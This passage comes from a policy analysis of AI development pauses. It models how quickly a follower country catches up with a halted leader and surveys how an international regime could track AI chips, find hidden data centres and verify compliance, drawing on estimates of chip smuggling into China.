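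A follower this dependent might slow down when the leader does. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese press reported that one reason was that copying could close the gap but would hardly ever let the company pull ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares this to the Soviet chip industry, which copied American designs and never caught up. The comparison is weaker if the leader stops, because a copier then has a fixed target and any original research it does will eventually put it ahead.

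### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan, an economist, models the follower's progress as the sum of these two sources:

dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γ_B·t) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The scale runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The left-hand side is the follower's speed.

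The first term on the right is the follower's own research. Its speed starts at a_B and grows at the rate γ_B as the follower gets more compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months but research capacity doubles only every year, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) represents AI's help with research. At the top of the scale, this help makes the same compute ten times as productive as at the bottom.

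The remaining term is diffusion. Each month the follower closes a fraction, δ, of the current gap through distillation, theft, hiring or reading published papers. Once the follower catches up, the term is zero because there is nothing left to copy.

A simplified version with a constant speed of research shows what happens when the leader halts. Suppose both countries advance one unit a month and the follower is six units behind. Each month the follower gains 0.2 units from its own research and 0.8 units from diffusion, which is 13.3 per cent of the gap.

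| Months after the leader halts | Remaining gap | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The follower was six months behind but takes 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap narrows. In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where u (here 4) is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

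Gan's full model, which includes growing compute and AI-assisted research, gives a similar result. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which had chosen them by judgement, and then solved for the amount of diffusion that would fit them. The 12 months is therefore an assumption rather than a prediction, and nobody has measured the 81 per cent.

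The result is sensitive to that share. With the same six-month gap, the follower catches up in 9.1 months if 61 per cent of its progress comes from diffusion, in 7.6 months if 41 per cent does, and in six months if none does. A leader that halted expecting a year's protection might therefore get only six months.

The rate of algorithmic progress gives a rough check on how soon a lab could catch up with a halted leader. A lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can do so once better methods have cut the compute required by a factor of 16. A December 2025 LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that the requirement might fall sixtyfold each year, in which case the lab would catch up in about eight months. One commenter thought that even a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall was too high an estimate of the gain from better methods, but that threefold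 was too low. At those rates, the lab would need between about ten months and two and a half years. Part of the past fall came from copying stronger models, so the fall would probably slow if the strongest models stopped improving.

### Slowing down or delaying release

A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the simplified example, the six-unit gap changes as follows:

| Leader's monthly progress | What happens to the gap |
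|---|---|
| 1.0 | It stays at 6 |
| 0.5 | It shrinks towards 2.25 and never closes |
| 0.2 | It shrinks towards zero and never quite closes |
| 0.1 | It closes after about 16 months, and the follower then leads |
| 0 | It closes after 12 months, and the follower then leads |

If the leader moves more slowly than 0.2, the speed of the follower's own research, the follower eventually passes it unless the leader reaches its goal first. Diffusion brings the follower close to the leader but fades as the gap closes, so near the point of overtaking, each country's progress in effect depends only on its own research.

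Slowing also shrinks the lead that would protect the leader if it later halted. At half speed the leader stays ahead indefinitely, but with a gap of 2.25 units, the follower would catch up only about seven months after a halt began.

In Gan's full model, the leader can stay ahead while spending just 0.86 per cent of its compute on capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. The threshold is this low because the follower's own research moves at 13 per cent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date, and because cutting research compute to a quarter only halves the speed. If the leader spends 0.5 per cent, it loses the lead after about 20 months.

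IFP's estimate suggests that the leader would need to keep up a much faster pace to stay ahead. If Chinese labs would trail by a steady 13 months without distillation, they already progress as fast as American labs on their own, and any lasting American slowdown would eventually let them overtake. At half speed, American labs would lose their lead within about two years, even if Chinese labs distilled nothing. The true minimum pace is probably somewhere between these extremes, because IFP's calculation removes only distillation. Chinese labs would still learn methods from American papers and products, and would learn less from them if American progress slowed.

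According to ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis, American labs would lose a good part of their lead, but probably not all of it, if their compute or their use of AI to automate research were restricted. The main reason is that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a lab that gives up much of its compute loses comparatively little capability. By IFP's rule, American labs with a 13-month lead would lose just over three months of it if they gave up half their compute, and six and a half months if they gave up three quarters.

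That reasoning applies to a single cut after which both sides keep growing at the same rate. If American compute stopped growing while China's doubled every six months, a 16-fold advantage would disappear in two years. China is short of chips and might not manage such growth, but a cap that never rises is much riskier for a lone leader than one that rises slowly. IFP proposes a conditional slowdown. Once automated AI research passed a preset danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move compute and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications.

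If American labs instead delayed public release, they would keep building at full speed but hold each new model back longer for testing. Suppose drafting saves Chinese labs six months and American labs add six months to their release schedule. The Chinese labs would then lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or even widen, though the public would see less of it.

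Delaying a model's release therefore avoids most of the harm that the objection predicts, but it also does less for safety than stopping development. It protects the public from a model that nobody has tested properly, while the labs reach dangerous capabilities just as soon as before. It does not prevent accidents inside a lab, and spies can still steal the weights of an unreleased model.

Even a country that could slow down safely might decide that its lead was too small. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting a clear answer from nobody. If every gain becomes a reason to seek a larger lead, export controls and defences against distillation will never produce the slowdown that some people hope they will allow.

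### When a coalition leaves others outside

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present MIRI's draft agreement, which covers the whole world because they think anything narrower would soon fail. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They accept that their plan would give up the American lead.

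The six-month figure is close to the current lag, so it holds only if Chinese labs keep up their pace with no new American models to copy. If Gan is right about how much diffusion matters, it is too low by up to half. The figure of a couple of years is a looser judgement about a developer that MIRI does not name. Both figures are for reaching today's frontier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much longer it would take to build something that could threaten the world.

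National chip totals are a poor guide to who could catch up. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will trail by only three to six months even if America has five times as much compute. Both countries now divide their chips among many companies and uses, and a government that put most of its chips into one project would get more from them. A pause by others would give a determined state a good reason to do that.

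A coalition can lengthen its lead by withholding chips and guarding its secrets. American chips will provide about two thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours, and Chinese firms rent most of their foreign compute, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Zhipu had postponed releases after the United States tightened the rental rules. Countries with smaller chip industries than China's would find it even harder to replace the chips a coalition withheld.

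The extra time is modest, though. In Gan's full model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9. A 10 per cent cut to either adds roughly 0.6 of a month. These measures could help a coalition through a short pause, but they would not make a long one safe from a follower as capable as China.

### Whether talent, money and models would move

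Limits in one country might also drive AI work to countries that take less care. Some companies already move work abroad to get around rules. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives full of training data, because their company had rented about 300 servers of Nvidia chips there. ByteDance runs a cluster of top Nvidia chips in Norway. A US limit that applied only to data centres in the US would be just as easy to avoid, so to stop its own companies, a country would have to regulate their training runs abroad as well.

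Researchers relocate less easily than training runs, but the United States is already attracting fewer of them, even without a pause in AI development. The number of AI researchers and engineers moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with an 80 per cent drop in 2025 alone, according to Stanford figures in SAN's *The US is winning the AI race but China might've found a shortcut*. China, meanwhile, is trying to bring its researchers home. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that the Trump administration could waste the American lead by pushing Chinese talent out.

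A pause could add to this if it left ambitious researchers with nothing to do. In the simplified example, researchers who raised the follower's own research speed by a quarter would cut its catch-up time from 12 months to just under 11. Doubling that speed would cut the time to about eight months, but migration alone seems unlikely to achieve this, because the newcomers would be joining labs that already have too few chips for their staff. However, some of them would bring secrets, which would speed up diffusion.

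Money could move faster than people. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A twentieth of the American money would more than double private investment in China. But Kyle Chan, who testified to a congressional committee in April 2026, blames Chinese labs' lack of compute on export controls as well as limited capital, and more money would remove only the second obstacle. ChinaTalk doubts that the revenue American labs lost by slowing down would necessarily go to Chinese ones.

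Open-weight models spread without anyone relocating. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and about 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, are built on a Chinese one, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. If the United States halted alone and Chinese companies kept publishing weights, anyone with enough chips could, within about a year, run a model as capable as the best American ones at the time of the halt. They could also remove its safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies. This is a serious drawback of halting alone, and it exists even if Beijing doesn't want to dominate anyone.

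Whether China would be the less careful place is debatable. Its regulators have slowed companies before. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that firms held back models for three to six months in 2023 while the government wrote its rules on generative AI. The tests that followed still take many hours of staff time, but most of that time goes to political and social content, which has little to do with losing control of a model.

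Beijing's attitude may change as Chinese models become more dangerous. In July 2026 Xi Jinping praised open source but said that AI must always stay under human control. According to ChinaTalk's scenarios for *China's Mythos Moment*, Reuters reported the same month that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such limits would slow the global spread of powerful weights, but Chinese labs could keep developing stronger models.

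## How a regime would track chips and look for hidden ones

If the United States and China stopped together, each would want evidence that the other had stopped. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what a party might want to check, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests, how people use the finished model and how much compute is behind it. Most designs for verification start with the chips. Inspectors would control new chips at the factories, find existing ones, gather them in monitored sites, check what their owners do with them and search for undeclared sites.

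A cheater needs only one of these steps to fail. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), named for the graphics processing units that do most AI work, sorts the measures in eight proposals by the problem each addresses: keeping new chips inside the system, detecting existing chips outside it, or preventing violations at monitored sites. It concludes that detecting outside chips will fail first. As methods improve, a dangerous project will need fewer chips, and small sites are hard to find.

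### New chips

A few firms dominate each stage of making an advanced AI chip:

| Stage | Dominant firms |
|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90 per cent of the market |
| Packaging processors and memory together | TSMC |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Making the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) |
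| Making the mirrors for those machines | Zeiss (Germany) |

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow every AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until it was running at a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, but selling chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. The equipment rule is stricter because a chip stays useful for only a few years, while a country that built factories as a member and then withdrew could keep making chips.

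China has the beginnings of a separate supply chain, including Huawei's chip designs and SMIC's factories, so foreign inspectors would need access there too. Taiwan presents a diplomatic problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but Beijing does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

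Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the chip supply is easy to control, because every important firm is in the United States, China or a country under the strong influence of one of them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. That bargaining could delay a regime and increase the concessions needed to set it up. It seems less likely to give a cheater a source of chips, since none of these countries would gain much by defying both Washington and Beijing.

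Koopmanschap and Barten think chip tracking would work with today's technology. If it failed, governments could halt chip production, because so few factories would have to close. Nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. A secret factory might become possible if cruder chips became good enough for dangerous work, but it would still be larger and easier to find than a secret data centre using its chips.

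In October 2026, a group of researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and switch to chips that can only run approved ones. Three members, all professors at Berkeley, explain the plan in an article for Mint. In some designs, the model's structure and weights are built into the circuits, so nobody can retrain it. Such chips already exist, but few buyers want them because new models keep replacing old ones. A pause would remove that drawback. Training chips would gradually go out of service, except perhaps in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research. The professors think the pause could last a decade or more.

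Under this plan, a smuggled new chip would be almost useless for a secret training run, so tracking every chip after it left the factory would matter less. But the old training chips would remain usable for years, and the professors accept that the pause might not last without a thorough enough census of those chips. A hardwired chip could also help a covert project indirectly, because an approved model good at programming could write code for researchers with hidden training chips.

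### Existing chips

Tracking only new chips would miss the millions that firms have already sold. These will soon be a small share of the world's compute, but Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters more than the share. Someone with a large enough stockpile could train a dangerous model no matter how many chips other people own.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown buyers. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. The data centres that Epoch AI has identified hold 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

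Governments could learn more by demanding customer records from Nvidia and TSMC, requiring owners to declare their chips and questioning the technicians who build data centres. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects such methods to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, say that about 99 per cent of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. No government has yet tried to count its chips this way. These legal powers would also work much better against companies that hide chips than against governments that do, and the objection is mainly about governments.

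Once the chips have been found, Scher and colleagues would require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. Chips spread over several buildings would count as one cluster if fast connections linked them. Each country would have 120 days to locate its clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available. After that, it would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

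Companies would keep ownership of their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Plan A proposes similar sites, called "whitesites", where American and Chinese auditors would inspect the other country's chips. Gathering chips in fewer places would also make them easier to switch off or destroy if a country breaks the agreement.

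### What the chips may do

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft would separately limit further training of models that predate the agreement to 10^23 FLOP, because governments cannot recall powerful models that developers have already published.

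These thresholds explain the limit of 16 chips. Running at half their maximum speed in a low-precision format, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 calculations a second. They would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week, but the ban threshold only after two years. Ten times as many chips would reach the ban threshold in ten weeks, so the draft forbids owners to combine small clusters.

Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. They would also cap the speed of any single cluster, one at the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s and the other at about 100,000. Higher limits are easier to enforce because a violator needs a much larger site, but they also allow far more capable models.

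Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, existing companies would keep training models in the monitored sites, and both countries would raise the ceiling on capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause, with AI at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and spend about ten years making it safe. A covert project would therefore compete with legal projects that were also advancing, whereas MIRI's draft or the hardwired pause would stop legal AI from advancing.

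At a monitored site, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference. Large training runs have traditionally needed chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while running a finished model requires far less. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with slow cables that allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. Scher and colleagues based this idea on the methods of 2025. Reinforcement learning makes it less effective, because a model in training spends much of its time generating attempts at a problem, which is inference.

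Checking that a model is not doing forbidden work is harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not do enough AI research for this to matter much. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of that research, so a regime that began now would have to monitor some inference too. As a fallback, the draft requires owners to turn off any group of chips if inspectors cannot tell what it is being used for.

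Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fallback reliable because someone can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. They also expect the checks at monitored sites to keep working even if a violation comes to require less compute, because inspectors would already be watching every chip.

Using several kinds of check at once makes cheating harder still. One of the eight proposals in their comparison has six largely independent layers. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices that inspectors attach, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88 per cent (1 − 0.7^6). The true figure would be lower because the layers are not fully independent. For example,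 a state that can frighten a whistleblower into silence can probably also coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

### Limits on research

Algorithmic progress would steadily weaken any limit on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that it has historically cut the necessary compute threefold each year, and they note that a single invention can do more. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current models, brought a 7.2-fold reduction. Their draft would therefore restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars could continue.

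Inspectors would enforce these limits by watching people. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and Scher and colleagues think that only a few hundred may be critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, while whistleblowers could receive money and asylum. Inspectors would probably notice a large secret programme, but they might miss a handful of people exploring an unfamiliar approach on ordinary computers. This gap is one of the weakest parts of the draft.

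Plan A would also slow the improvement of methods, but it would make research public instead of restricting who may share it. Commenters on the announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, disagreed about this choice. One thought a published breakthrough might let almost anyone build a superhuman AI on modest hardware. This commenter wanted to limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and to place Chinese and American officials in each other's labs. Another replied that both governments would then know the breakthrough, and each could use it secretly.

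Neither secrecy nor publication protects a regime for long against a method that needs very few chips. Secrecy would keep the method from small groups and most other states, but the two governments best able to run a large covert project would still have it. Publication would let outside experts see the danger coming, but it would also tell every possible cheat what to do.

### Searching for undeclared sites

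Anthropic said in June 2026 that AI training is easier to hide than missile silos. A silo has one purpose, so an analyst who finds one on a satellite image knows what it is for. Data centres have thousands of legitimate uses, and a satellite image doesn't show what the computers inside are doing.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of finding violations by the access or hardware rules they depend on. Some need little or no help from the suspected state, some need its permission, and some depend on rules about the chips themselves. Cooperation matters in the search for hidden sites too:

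| Method | Cooperation it needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Aircraft and drones | Access to airspace | They see only the outside of a building |
| Electricity records | Help from power companies | Many other customers use power steadily |
| Sales records and building permits | Varies | Small sites leave fewer records |
| Spies and whistleblowers | None from the government | Somebody who knows must be willing to talk |

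Satellites can find a large data centre mainly because of its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs more cooling equipment than is normal for a building of its size. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. In a test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than outsiders, so the test doesn't establish the smallest site that anyone can find.

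Electricity records alone would not be enough to find hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Many cryptocurrency mines, factories and hospitals also draw steady power, so investigators would have to combine electricity records with other sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company announcements, which are not reliable enough alone.

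These limits apply only if nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state makes a serious effort at concealment, inspectors cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one near the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

Hidden training runs would get harder to find every year, because better methods would let them use fewer chips. At the historical rate of improvement, a run that needs 10,000 chips when the agreement begins would need about 1,100 two years later and about 120 after four. A satellite might find a site with 10,000 chips but would probably miss the smaller ones. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before the other parts of the system, and why MIRI considers limits on research essential.

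MIRI's limit of 16 chips is also far below what outsiders can detect. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. To find sites with between 16 and several thousand chips, a regime would depend largely on each country's own police, regulators and sales records. A private company would have good reason to fear these checks, but a government running a secret project could tell its police and regulators to ignore it. Scher and colleagues accept that declarations and domestic searches may not provide enough assurance against such a government. They would add foreign intelligence and challenge inspections, which let other parties demand access to a suspicious site.

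Chips are easiest to hide before an agreement takes effect and in its first months. After that, if inspectors controlled every new chip, a hidden stockpile could not grow and its chips would age. Scher and colleagues considered a gradual start, in which countries would declare sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 within the following 30 days. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give a cheat more time to hide smaller clusters. Long negotiations carry a similar risk, because a government that expects a deal can set chips aside before counting begins.

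### Inspection and military secrets

A state that isn't cheating may still refuse inspections because they could make it less secure. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough transparency to prove that each side is complying, but not so much that it endangers the side under inspection. If no level of transparency meets both conditions, rivals keep arming even when a deal would leave them both better off. One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War, where inspections thorough enough to settle doubts about its weapons could also have exposed it to attack.

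Data centres raise the same problem, because the chips that inspectors want to examine may also run military software, analyse intelligence or hold a company's most valuable model. A complete register of sites would also give an attacker a list of targets. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that other states could disable chips once they are gathered together, because that threat should deter cheating. But a general might see it as a reason not to sign.

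The earlier deterrence example shows how inspections that expose secrets can prevent a deal. In that example, a state gets 70 from complying, and a detection chance of 0.375 deters it from cheating. Suppose it would get 60 with no agreement. If inspections expose its secrets, it loses the same amount whether it complies or cheats, so the chance of detection needed to deter it does not change. But if that loss is more than 10, the state will not join, because complying would leave it with less than 60.

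| Type of inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Cost of exposed secrets | Value of complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional visits | 0.25 | 4 | 66 | The state joins and cheats |
| Full access to every site | 0.60 | 15 | 55 | The state refuses to join |
| Devices that report only violations | 0.50 | 4 | 66 | The state joins and complies |

These figures are invented, but they show why researchers are trying to design checks that reveal whether a site is following the rules and little else. In one method, a data centre's operator regularly records a cryptographic fingerprint of its work, a short code that changes if anyone alters the underlying data. Inspectors later pick a few periods at random and rerun the declared work on secure equipment inside the site. If the fingerprints match, the inspectors know the record for those periods is true without having to take the model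 or its data away.

Random checks can catch false records even if they cover only a small share of the periods. If 5 per cent of the periods have false records and a rerun always exposes them, checking 50 periods gives a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 per cent are false, the chance falls to about 40 per cent. These checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about, so they cannot find a secret site.

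*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a privacy-preserving system that technicians could fit to existing data centres in rival states. Friedman doubts that any such system can remove the need for trust. Each government would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, the first declarations of chips and the body that settles disputes, and believe that the other side was not using inspections to spy. Beijing would worry about hidden functions in an American-built device, and Washington would worry about them in a Chinese one. Building and testing the device together would reduce that suspicion but not eliminate it.

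Military sites are especially difficult to monitor. Scher and colleagues would allow more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visits at sensitive sites, though they admit that unequal rules might seem unfair. These sites are also the obvious place to hide a covert project. Countries would more readily sign an agreement that exempted them from close inspection, but they could also violate it much more easily.

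Plan A's monitoring could also expose citizens to their own governments. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that optical taps in the data centres would make it technically trivial for a state to read almost anything people ask an AI. Plan A would promise some users that nobody would keep their data, but the post finds nothing in the plan that would force governments to honour the promise. One of the plan's creators replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of use had this protection, and that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives.

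### What exists and what does not

A regime that began tomorrow could use satellites, customer records, interviews, cameras, seals and inspectors, and it could cut the power to a site. Most methods that would protect secrets or reduce the number of inspectors need more work. Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), find that governments could use existing hardware to verify some agreements, while others would need major investment. They think that with a serious effort, governments could verify limits on data-centre AI within a few years.

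Other estimates are similar. Scher and colleagues cite a forecast that chips with monitoring features secure enough for rival states would take two to five years, and that cruder versions would take months. They hope engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Astral Codex Ten expects Plan A's monitoring equipment to take one to two years. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

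Progress has been slower than these forecasts require. Friedman points out that Plan A's assessment lists core work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track, even though the scenario puts nearly all the world's compute under inspection within about three years. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for an independent team to attack the proposed systems and publish the results, including the failures. IFP wants the US government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures before the two countries need them. Otherwise, they would have to choose between admitting foreign inspectors to their most sensitive data centres and switching the chips off.

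## How many chips could be hidden and what they could do

No AI treaty exists yet, so the closest test of whether chips can be hidden from one is the American effort, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice American rules generally allowed.

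### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from evidence about chips leaving lawful supply chains and once from evidence about the black market inside China, and then combined the two estimates.

For the supply side, Epoch AI listed a dozen cases of alleged smuggling from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine tenths of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are newer models, equal to about 111,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowered the total because prosecutors have not yet proved most of the allegations and some of the chips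 may never have reached China. It then raised the result to allow for undetected smuggling.

The scaling depends on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Suppose the known cases brought 150,000 H100-equivalents into China. If they are 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000. At 25 per cent it is 600,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million. That range is nearly as wide as Epoch AI's supply-side interval, which runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million with a median of 530,000.

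To estimate the black market, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. One newspaper had found more than 70 dealers in 2024, and another had found nearly 100. Some dealers sold a few dozen chips a month, while one described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI therefore allowed for sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year, and added some for buyers who bypass dealers. This method gives a median of 700,000 chips, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

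The two results overlap, which is mildly reassuring, though some of the same chips probably appear in both. Earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk are also close, but they add little independent support because Epoch AI modelled its black-market calculation on CNAS's, and ChinaTalk's analyst started from CNAS's figure for 2024.

Critics of a global regime can point out that the smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute, or more than half at the top of the interval. Supporters can reply that 660,000 H100-equivalents was only about 3 per cent of the world's compute, roughly what one American lab, xAI, had at the time. The share of world compute matters most if legal projects keep advancing. If they stop, the absolute number matters most, because one lab's worth of chips could be enough to overtake them.

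### How a treaty would differ from export controls

The United States has had to enforce its export controls without China's help. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of restricted chips, and GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that public records show Chinese universities and research institutes buying them as recently as November 2026. A treaty would require Beijing to ban this trade. Dealers who now advertise online would have to hide from Chinese police, and their customers would have to hide the chips from inspectors. But a ban would do little to restrain a project the Chinese government ran itself.

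Enforcement outside China has also been weak. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to penalties. The Super Micro servers went through OBON, a company in Bangkok. According to officials cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to run them. Conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels from real servers to dummies for inspectors to find. GZERO Media reports that local salespeople, who had an incentive to sell, often carried out the checks on buyers. Until November 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence.

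A regime that registered every chip and its location would have caught a buyer with nowhere to put its servers, so private smugglers could probably do less under a serious treaty than they have done so far.

It may understate what a government could do. A state that plans to break a treaty does not need to smuggle in chips, because it can leave those it already owns out of its declaration. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that American chipmakers received approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese buyers. Reuters dates the approvals to the six months from December 2025. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so if all those chips were delivered, they would supply more compute than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. American sales records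 would help inspectors ask about those chips, but not about chips that Huawei made in China.

A treaty would also make hidden chips more valuable. Chinese companies have had less need to smuggle chips because they could rent them. They lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to figures in The Korea Times. A worldwide limit on training would remove that option. Most companies would still gain little from hidden chips, since they could hardly sell a model that they had no legal means of training, but a government that wanted AI for military use would not need to sell it.

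### What a government could set aside

Forecasters for the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimated that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) if it began preparing a year before an agreement. They assumed that China would hide the chips competently and that the United States would carry out the plan's policies competently. The estimate covers what China could take without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", so American officials might still have strong suspicions.

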